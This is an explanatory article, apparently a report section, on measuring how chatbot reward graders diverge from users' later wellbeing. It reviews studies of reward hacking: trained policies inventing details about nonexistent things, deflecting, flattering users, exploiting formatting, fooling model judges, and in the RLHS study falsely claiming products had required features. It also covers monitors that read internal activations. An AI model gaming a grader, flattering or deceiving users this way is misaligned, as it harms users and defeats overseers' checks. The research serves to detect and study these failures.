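To find out which behaviours had earned the extra reward, Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest reply about an invented item is that the policy can't verify it.

| Policy | Capture index | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
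|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen, Llama proxy | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen proxy scored confident invented details higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The starting models already did this most of the time, so training strengthened an existing habit. The policies trained against the Llama proxy changed far more. They learned to deflect, typically by explaining how the user could look up the answer. The two proxies were equally accurate but led to nearly opposite faults, and the capture index does not show which fault a policy has learned.

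Policies also repeated a user's wrong suggestion, a form of flattery that the gold models scored 0.40 to 1.43 SD lower. The proxies scored such replies about the same as others, and the behaviour did not become more common. So flattery may stay at its original level if the grader scores it the same as other replies, but will probably become more common if the grader scores it higher. It's worth checking which of these applies to a wellbeing grader before training starts. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) goes further and tries to predict how far each behaviour will shift after a given change to the reward model.

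The last column of the table weakens the claim that the extra training did little harm. Correct answers became rarer in all four combinations, and in one they almost disappeared. The gold curve did not collapse because the ordinary evaluation prompts rarely tested for these failures. A chatbot's average endorsement could likewise stay level while the chatbot fails the few users who ask about debt or an abusive partner.

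A better-trained proxy wasted less of the optimization. Wang and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection at n = 64, not with reinforcement learning. The mean capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. Developers of a wellbeing grader can't simply copy this remedy, because the gold model itself supplied the labels, whereas they would need tens of thousands of delayed endorsements.

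### Wasted optimization or real decline

The gap between the two curves can widen when a policy has stopped improving or when it is getting worse. A wider gap can even accompany a better policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning initially had a wider gap than best-of-n because it needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Their KL penalty also widened the gap, because it raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy without changing the gold score at that distance.

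Gold scores can decline even when the grader uses a rubric, which is closer to a wellbeing grader than a trained reward model is. When *Rubric Dropout* trained a policy on medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell over the next 360 steps while the proxy's score climbed to 72%. In the same paper's science runs, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These gold scores came from prompts outside the training distribution, where the declines were largest. Real users may see similar declines, since no training set fully covers their problems.

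The accuracy of Sahoo and Shenk's legal model fell after hardly any initial rise. On 84 held-out questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a separate set of 320 questions, the model at the end of training missed 141 that it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously missed. The reward had almost no connection with correctness, so optimizing it could produce little real improvement, even early in training.

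Some papers use "overoptimization" for both outcomes, but others don't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines it strictly, requiring the true reward to fall as the proxy reward rises. By that standard, most of Wang and colleagues' runs were barely overoptimized, although about half of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in true reward. If an audit reports "overoptimization" without showing the endorsement curve, a developer won't know whether to stop wasting computing time or to withdraw a harmful checkpoint.

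A second model judge can't always detect overoptimization. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which policies for school mathematics trained on a judge's verdicts without access to the answers. The judge passed more and more solutions but accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the errors. The paper also cites a finding that training with judges that reason before scoring produced policies that did well under a gold judge, partly through adversarial outputs, which earn high scores without deserving them. In such a case both curves rise together, so a small gap between them doesn't rule out overoptimization. Later reports from users would be a more independent check, if they are good enough.

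### Retraining the reward model

When a reward model is no longer a reliable proxy, developers can replace it. In iterated training, they collect new labels on the current policy's replies, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again. The new reward model's training data includes the kinds of reply that exploited the old one.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay constant, the final gold score is:

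gold score = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Retraining doesn't change the term containing a, so the formula predicts that it won't reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and no method eliminated the problem. The most robust method was to restart the policy from its original version every round, which sacrificed some flexibility in optimization. That method violates the formula's assumptions that each round continues from the last and that the distances add up. The experiment and the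 formula both show diminishing returns, but the experiment doesn't confirm the formula.

Even a more sophisticated grader needs to be checked during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, graders that write out their reasoning did better on validation tasks than graders that give only an answer, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

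### Signals from inside the models

Fresh labels are expensive, so some researchers look for signs of overoptimization in the networks' internal states, which are the vectors a network computes while producing its output. These signs can be measured at every training step without user reports.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each reply into a small vector that keeps what helps to predict human preferences and discards the rest. The detector then works as follows:

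1. It computes these vectors for replies from the policy before reinforcement learning, and records their mean and how they vary together.
2. For each new reply, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from that mean. This distance counts a deviation as larger in directions where the original replies varied little.
3. It calculates how improbable such a distance would be for an original reply, and flags the new reply if the probability is below a threshold such as 1%.
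4. The share of flagged replies is the warning signal.

In four language models trained against a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues point out that the rise coincides with the appearance of outliers, which is true by definition because the share counts outliers. The more informative result is that replies GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were among the outliers, while normal replies from the trained models stayed close to the original ones.

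GPT-4 identified these cases using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, missing the point, and wordy or repetitive text. We don't know whether users would have regretted the flagged conversations. The detector measures departure from the original policy, so a chatbot that found a better way to discuss family debts might also set it off. It also depends on the InfoRM reward model, since outliers in a standard reward model's internal states did not reliably indicate hacking. A team whose grader is a prompted language model would have to train an InfoRM model alongside it.

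*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests monitors that read the policy's internal states. They could often detect reward hacking before a reply was complete, even when the visible text looked harmless or ambiguous. The paper recommends using such monitors as an early warning alongside judges of the finished output.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which uses the policy's internal states to prevent overoptimization but gives no warning of it. R2M feeds the latest internal states into the reward model and updates a small part of that model after every training step. The update needs no new labels because it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected example. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's accuracy on held-out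 preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. The policies' win rates on a chat benchmark were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with a frozen reward model.

Those are substantial gains, but the examples come from the reward model's own scores. If the model consistently overrates flattery, the flattering reply becomes the preferred example. R2M would also break the audit's rule of keeping the grader fixed, and the updated reward model gave systematically higher rewards than the frozen one.

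### Where users differ from a gold model

A gold reward model returns scores immediately. Wang and colleagues' runs took 7.4 to 8.8 hours each, so about 40 could finish in sequence before the answers to a two-week survey came back. Because the gold model frequently scored replies to the same prompts, the plateau was visible and differences between prompts didn't affect the comparison. An audit that surveys users, by contrast, has only a few checkpoints, each with different users and problems, and many of those users never reply.

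That noise would hide small declines. Detecting a drop of 0.10 SD, the largest in Wang and colleagues' main runs, would take about 1,570 completed answers per checkpoint by the sample-size formula from the previous section. A survey of ordinary size could show that the gap had widened in those runs, but it could not distinguish their plateau from a slow decline.

A gold model can also score conversations that never took place. Wang and colleagues stripped the headings and bullet points from replies, scored them again, and found that formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when a Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen proxy. Later endorsement can't be collected for the edited replies, because no user received them.

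The gold model also has disadvantages in this comparison. In these experiments the proxy learned from the gold model's own labels, and both models score only the text. Wang and colleagues' proxies correlated with the gold score at about 0.71, well above the 0.4 assumed for users in the worked example. At the weaker correlation, noise alone would produce a capture index of 0.6, compared with 0.29 in their experiment, so their figures can't be used to decide what counts as a high index in a user audit. Gao and colleagues name another source of overoptimization that their design leaves out, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. If replies score well with both models but turn out badly for users, the gold curve rises with the proxy curve.

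## Do users' later reports differ from early scores?

Users' later reports often differ from early scores, but not always in the same direction. No published study appears to have run the full audit, but several cover parts of it. Some collect ratings before and after people learn the outcome, some compare a model's assessments of transcripts with users' own reports, and others track mood or loneliness for weeks. Unlike the gold-model experiments, these studies involve people who can discover that a convincing reply was wrong.

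### Ratings before and after the outcome

The sharpest reversal comes from shopping advice. In *RLHS*, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot sees a table with each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask. She has one firm requirement, for example 8K resolution. Because the researchers know what the table contains, they can calculate how well she did:

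- If she buys nothing, her utility is 0.
- If she buys a product without the required feature, her utility is −1.
- If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

During training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. It chose the better of two conversations, and the chatbot learned from those choices, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning (PPO) or directly from the pairs (DPO). The simulated customer also rated its satisfaction, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −1 to 1. When it gave its feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. These are the final values for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B:

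| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 on the original 1-to-5 scale. Since −1 is the lowest possible utility, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The rating instructions reserved the top score for accurate information, but the simulated customers could not see the table, so a confident false claim earned the same score as a true one.

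Checking the simulated customer against people would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement makes sense because the people couldn't see the table either. A grader can therefore agree perfectly with human raters and still reward deception if both are missing the same information.

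The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They randomly assigned half to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on feedback the simulated customer gave after learning the outcome. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

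| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are about equal. If the second chatbot stands in for the audit's reference checkpoint, the first chatbot's early rating is 0.05 SD higher and its later rating is 0.96 SD lower, which gives a gap of about 1.0. With ratings as spread out as these, an audit could detect a difference this large in later ratings with about 25 respondents per chatbot.

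The first rating also seems to have become less informative. Participants who gave higher first ratings tended to achieve higher utility with the chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This is weaker evidence than the fall in ratings because the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed, but it is the pattern to expect when a policy has learned to exploit a measure.

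Half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes, and they didn't spend their own money. The researchers also told buyers the one fact that determined whether the advice was good. The woman whose brother wanted money will never get such a clear answer, since she can't know how he would have reacted to a different message. The study therefore shows how much a rating can change when people learn the truth, but not how much they learn in two weeks of ordinary life.

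People can also fail to complain because they never learn enough to see a problem. In one example from the simulated training, a chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome recommended a suitable dishwasher at $950 without mentioning an equally suitable one at $770. The customer found that her dishwasher met the requirement, so she had no reason to be dissatisfied.

### A large trial of personal advice

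The closest published pairing of a model grader with users' reports from weeks later is in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants completed a second survey. In the advice groups, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions.

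The main grader in this trial was a small Llama model trained to predict how harmful experts would rate a piece of advice. The researchers paid clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate thousands of pieces of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The experts agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35, and the researchers dropped the least consistent experts and the most disputed examples before training the grader. The grader distinguished safe advice (0 or 1) from harmful advice (3 or 4) with 96% accuracy, but it predicted the exact rating only 70% of the time.

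The grader checked every message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any message the grader flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and concluded that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one of these.

The grader found almost nothing wrong with the advice, and weeks later the advice groups' wellbeing was no better than the control group's. These results are compatible, even though they look like a gap between the grader and its users, because advice can be harmless without helping. The harm scores also couldn't predict who would benefit, since they were nearly the same for everyone, and the filter had removed the messages that might have shown whether bad scores went with bad outcomes.

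The second survey included a question that comes close to measuring delayed endorsement: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The answers were about the same in the advice groups and the control group. People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, but this difference was just as large when the advice concerned a hobby. The difference may reflect a general benefit of acting on suggestions, or a habit of giving researchers positive answers. Someone auditing a single checkpoint would have found contented users but could not have distinguished between these explanations.

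The wellbeing scores moved in the opposite direction from the scores in the shopping study. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed a hobby. At the second survey, they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval: 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). The early measurement made the advice look worse than it turned out to be, so a grader that scored users' mood at the end of the conversation would have penalized chatbots for letting people talk about their problems.

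Because the control group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It can compare versions of the chatbot, since the researchers randomly varied its instructions and its access to participants' personal details. No other study here comes closer to comparing checkpoints. Access to personal details raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised wellbeing at the second survey by 0.05. Neither the instructions about safety nor those about giving concrete advice detectably changed later wellbeing, even with about 2,000 people in the advice groups. Neighbouring checkpoints may differ just as little in their effect on users.

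Luettgau and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the transcripts for several kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The overall score did not reliably predict whether people later followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them or sought their approval. Flattery may not be the cause, since users who invite it may also be quicker to act. Still, the result is a reason not to replace the endorsement question with "Did you take the advice?", because a checkpoint might do well on that question by flattering users.

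### Transcripts and self-reports

If a conversation's text contained everything relevant to the user's wellbeing, a good enough grader would make surveys unnecessary. Three studies provide evidence about how much of this information the text contains, although none of them scored conversations for benefit to the user.

The smallest study is *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on Replika, a companion chatbot. It analyses 36,027 messages from 52 people who had used Replika for 21 days in an earlier trial. The thesis codes 16 behaviours of the chatbot and 28 of the users, and relates them to participants' reports of how much they liked the chatbot and of their own wellbeing. These two measures did not correlate with each other, and they were associated with largely different behaviours. People who liked the chatbot more tended to treat it as a closer companion, but they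 also expressed more distress and criticised themselves more often. Declines in self-esteem and social health were associated with a mostly separate set of distress markers.

With a sample of 52, the thesis can't rule out a modest link between liking and wellbeing. A correlation had to exceed about 0.27 to reach significance, and even a true correlation of 0.38 would have gone undetected one time in five. The thesis also compares satisfaction with a wellbeing report, rather than an early rating with a later rating of the same conversation.

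The thesis also tested OpenAI's Model Spec Eval, which automatically checks replies against the company's published rules for model behavior. On 32 of the chatbot's replies, all from days when users had disclosed a crisis, it reliably flagged failures in acute crises, was inconsistent when users were distressed but not in crisis, and almost never flagged sycophancy. This sample is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but the judge in EUDAIMONIA also had trouble with flattery.

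Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT Media Lab ran a much larger study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or language that suggested dependence on the chatbot. They also surveyed 4,076 users about how they felt about ChatGPT. The model's results correlated with the survey answers, so a model reading transcripts can detect some of what users report.

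These classifiers flag emotional cues, which may accompany either help or harm. If someone admitted to being lonely, the conversation would trigger one of them no matter how well the chatbot responded. Users answered the survey during the study period, not after a set delay, and its questions covered ChatGPT in general rather than particular conversations. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples and present the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgments of single conversations.

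Their finding about heavy users matters more for the audit. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, but a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Harm confined to that group would barely change the average endorsement, and a small survey would include too few heavy users to analyse separately.

The accompanying trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free topics. At the end of week four, people with personal topics were slightly lonelier than people with free topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. An evaluator's conclusion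 about whether personal conversations helped therefore depends on which of these measures they give more weight.

People who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among those who talked the longest. This compares people who chose to talk for different lengths of time, so it doesn't show that the benefit wears off over the month. Lonelier people may have talked longer. The voices also made people talk longer (6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text), so the main analysis, which adjusted for time, may have removed part of the effect it was meant to estimate.

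### Mood today and loneliness next month

Short-term relief also doesn't always lead to long-term benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which students chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, texted another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but on day 15 the chatbot had not reduced their loneliness.

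A grader that scored Sam's transcripts for signs of relief would probably have rated them highly, and correctly so. But loneliness differs from mood, and students completed the full loneliness questionnaire only at the start and on day 15. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can improve mood without reducing loneliness, but not that students changed their minds about the conversations.

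In a large pre-registered experiment with French adults, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. According to Fortune (2026), participants also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Fréget's guess, he told the magazine, was that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out.

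Participants in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues became slightly less lonely on average, which seems to show the reverse. But everyone in that trial used a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change. The French experiment had a control group to deal with this problem, and the audit runs all its checkpoints in the same weeks for the same reason.

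Fréget and colleagues asked people about their lives rather than about particular conversations. Someone might later judge each of the 28 conversations worthwhile and still end the month lonelier, because the conversations took time away from evenings with friends. Their result is a good reason to doubt that pleasant conversations make life better overall, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular grader overrates such conversations.

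Even in a year-long study, the result can depend on which questionnaire is used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people's use of social chatbots increased, their loneliness later increased too, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use had no significant later effect, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

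### How the delay changes the result

Users' early approval can also match later results. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, participants liked the chatbot on the first day, and it did help. The trial randomly assigned 254 adults either to one conversation of about 20 minutes, in which the chatbot challenged painful beliefs about the breakup, or to surveys alone. Seven days later, distress had fallen by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 points in the control group, a difference of 0.70 SD. People who reported a sudden insight straight after the session improved by about 4 points more than others, so at least one early report helped predict the later outcome.

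After about 36 days, the chatbot group was still ahead, but by only 0.26 SD. Its members had not relapsed, and their distress was 9.84 points below its starting level. The control group's distress had also fallen, by 7.26 points, since most people eventually get over a breakup. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened without it.

Suppose a grader had scored these conversations when they ended and credited the chatbot with a benefit of 0.70 SD. A survey after one week would have found no gap between the scores and users' reports, but a survey after five weeks would have found a gap of 0.44 SD. The later survey would also have needed more respondents. By the formula used earlier for the worked example, detecting a benefit of 0.70 SD takes about 32 respondents per group, and detecting one of 0.26 SD takes about 232.

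The chatbot's lead shrank by about 3 points between the two surveys, partly because the mix of respondents changed. Among the 150 people who answered both, the control group caught up by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The one-month survey was also an exploratory addition, sent only to people who had completed the first day's survey. The trial suggests that the size of a gap depends on the delay, but it can't show how fast benefits fade.

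The trial measured distress rather than endorsement, and the effects on the two need not fade together. Someone who recovered three weeks sooner thanks to a conversation might be just as glad of it a year later, when everyone else has recovered. The control group had no chatbot, so part of the benefit may have come from telling the story to something that replied. Two checkpoints would both provide that, so the difference between them would probably be much smaller than 0.70 SD.

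The breakup chatbot contained something like a grader. After each message, a second call to the language model checked the conversation against five milestones, such as whether the user had expressed a new insight. The trial's analysis of what drove the improvement used participants' own reports of insight, not these milestones. Correlating the milestones with distress a week later would have directly tested how well a model's reading of a transcript predicts the user's later state.

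Benefits may also grow with time. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 students at three US institutions access to Flourish, an app with a wellbeing chatbot, and put the rest on a waiting list. The app users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six, but the difference between those two figures is well within the margin of error. Negative feelings, depression and anxiety did not improve detectably. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

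The students kept using Flourish throughout the six weeks, whereas the people in the breakup trial had a single conversation. The later survey in the student trial therefore measured the effect of more conversations as well as more time. An audit has a similar problem if users keep talking to the chatbot before they answer questions about one earlier conversation. By day 14, the woman with the brother may have had ten more conversations about him, and her answer about the first would partly reflect the later ones.

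## What else can widen the gap?

The gap can widen for reasons other than overfitting. The most common is that the score is an imprecise measure of users' benefit, so when training raises the score, the benefit rises by less. Auditors have to subtract this expected shortfall first, then check whether the grader, the mix of users or the way people answer the survey has changed.

### The expected shortfall

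Noise alone creates a gap, through the regressional version of Goodhart's law described earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

If training only makes the policy favour conversations that the grader already preferred, endorsement should rise by r times the grader gain, where r is the correlation between grader scores and endorsement at the reference checkpoint. The expected gap is therefore (1 − r) × grader gain. Gao and colleagues derive the rule in raw units, where the true gain is the proxy's gain multiplied by variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise). That fraction equals r², and dividing each gain by its own SD changes the multiplier from r² to r. *Rethinking Reward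 Model Evaluation* derives the same proportional shrinkage.

With the assumed correlation of 0.4, the rule gives these results for the three invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Grader gain (SD) | Expected endorsement gain | Observed endorsement gain | Unexplained shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.25 | none |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

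Imprecision explains the whole gap at A, 0.60 of the 0.75 at B, and 0.72 of the 1.10 at C, so most of the raw gap was to be expected.

The unexplained part of the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself. With 118 respondents per checkpoint, each shortfall has a 95% interval of about ±0.3, because the correlation, like the averages, comes from a sample. C's shortfall is just distinguishable from zero, but B's isn't. Reliably detecting a shortfall of 0.15 would take about 880 respondents per checkpoint.

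The noise may also come from the survey. Even if a grader's scores equaled each user's true benefit, their correlation with survey answers might be only 0.4, because the answers also depend on users' moods and how generously they rate things. A true gain of 1.0 SD would then raise the survey average by only 0.4 of the survey's own, much larger SD. That leaves a gap of 0.6 even with a perfect grader, so a raw gap can't show that a grader is bad.

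### When the rule holds

The rule assumes that endorsement rises linearly with the grader's score, and that training stays within the range of conversations that the reference checkpoint already produces. *Embedded Agency* compares leaving that range to extrapolating rather than interpolating. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, an error that its readings in ordinary weather don't reveal.

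The experiments with gold reward models offer a rough test of this simple formula. For the proxies that Wang and colleagues used, noise alone should produce a capture index of about 0.29. Under best-of-n selection, the average index across the four combinations of policy and proxy was close to that, at 0.31, with a range of 0.24 to 0.37.

Reinforcement learning did no worse at first. At the same distance from the original policy (4 nats), its capture index averaged 0.16 and ranged from −0.14 to 0.45. By the end of training, the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats away, and the index was well above what noise predicts in all four combinations. Formatting eventually earned one Qwen policy about a third of its unbacked reward, but contributed nothing at step 100 or when the proxy only selected replies. The policy had therefore learned a habit that selection couldn't supply, which may help explain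 why the index rose.

A third assumption is that the correlation the auditors measure across users also applies when training changes the replies a given user receives. Someone with a simple problem may get a high-scoring conversation and be glad of it two weeks later whatever the chatbot said. Such users raise the correlation, but training can't turn hard problems into simple ones. If much of the 0.4 comes from differences between problems, the expectation for B and C should be lower than the table shows, which makes the unexplained shortfall smaller.

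Auditors could measure the right expectation directly by adding one more group of users. For each message from this group, the reference checkpoint writes several replies and the grader chooses which one to send. Selection alone raises their grader scores, and the users' later endorsement shows how much benefit that brings. This requires at least another hundred or so respondents, and I know of no audit that has done it, but it would replace the most doubtful number in the calculation.

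### The calibration-curve test

The calibration curve plots average endorsement at each level of grader score, so it can test for overfitting without assuming that endorsement rises linearly with score. If training only selects conversations that the grader already preferred, more conversations get high scores, but the curve doesn't move. If the policy has learned to earn points without helping users, the curve drops because users give lower endorsement at the same grader score.

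In the worked example, each extra grader point at the reference checkpoint goes with about 0.43 points of endorsement, and users whose conversations scored 8 would give an average answer of about 5.7. If C's shortfall is the same at every score, users whose conversations with C got the same score would average about 5.0. Something other than selection must then have affected those conversations or users.

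Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a formal version of this test for comparing chatbots:

1. Collect the expensive outcome for a sample of the original policy's conversations, and fit a curve that predicts it from the judge's score. The curve can take any shape as long as it never slopes downwards.
2. Collect the outcome for a small sample of the new policy's conversations.
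3. Subtract the curve's prediction from each outcome and test whether the average difference is zero.

If it isn't, they recommend refitting the curve for the new policy or making no claim about its absolute quality. They stress that the test can fail even when the users' prompts are identical, because a new style of reply may interact with the judge's biases.

They tried it on 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. A curve fitted on one policy also worked for a near-copy, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the curve overestimated average quality by 0.31, and the test detected the error. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were fairly easy. GPT-5 judged the outcomes instead of users, and a deliberately unhelpful policy is easier to detect than one trained for weeks to score well with a grader.

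As with the mean gap, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately, but with 118 respondents, thirds are more realistic. If scores are roughly normal, about 21% of C's conversations score above 9, compared with 2% of the reference checkpoint's. That 2% is two or three users, too few to estimate the curve reliably at the top of the range, where overfitting is most likely. Running more conversations with the reference checkpoint and surveying everyone whose conversation scored high would fix this.

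A new version of the grader or a different mix of users can also lower the curve, so a lower curve doesn't prove overfitting.

### A changed grader

The audit scores all its transcripts with one fixed grader, but keeping the grader fixed can be difficult if another company hosts it. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a version update or a change to the prompt can alter a grader's scoring without notice. If the old version graded the reference transcripts and a new one that scores 0.5 points higher graded C's, the gap at C is 0.33 SD too wide. Correcting it would reduce C's grader gain to 0.87 SD and its unexplained shortfall from 0.38 to 0.25.

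The paper's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with human labels. The current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot affects new conversations but not the anchors, so if the anchors' scores move, the judge must have changed. Auditors could do the same with a few dozen reference transcripts. Comparing new scores with saved ones is enough to reveal a change in the judge, and the human labels also show whether the new version is closer to people's judgments or further from them.

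*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, found that subtracting a constant often isn't enough to correct for a changed grader. A new version can score everything higher or lower, rank items differently, or lose its ability to tell them apart, and these changes occur independently. Newer versions aren't consistently stricter or more lenient. The paper recommends testing the new judge on anchors before it scores anything important. If only the overall level has moved, subtracting a constant is enough. If the ranking has changed, the old transcripts need new scores, and if the judge can no longer tell items apart, it shouldn't be used.

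Deliberate improvements to a judge's prompt carry the same risk. According to *PromptOps* (2026), a revision that fixes known mistakes can introduce new ones on cases the judge previously handled well.

### Different users, and what the grader doesn't know about them

An unchanged judge's scores can match people's judgments less closely when the conversations change, which *PromptOps* calls *judge drift*. Randomly assigning users to checkpoints during the same weeks should keep the groups similar. But in practice, developers may release checkpoints one after another, or a news story may send many people with money worries to whichever checkpoint is live.

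The mix of users matters because the grader has so little information about them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much a model judge's safety ratings change when it is told who is asking. They had three chatbots answer questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. The judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one.

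One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot's reply recommended a moderate calorie deficit. That is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. These are the average scores for GPT-5's answers:

| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 5.0 |
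| Low-vulnerability user | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| High-vulnerability user | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The other two chatbots showed the same pattern. Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to the questions and had the chatbots answer again. For highly vulnerable users, the score with a profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without one.

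Kempermann and colleagues did not compare their judge with human experts, and a judge given a list of misfortunes may give it too much weight. So the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The direction also fits the example of the woman with the brother, in which the grader was not given any information about the gambling debts.

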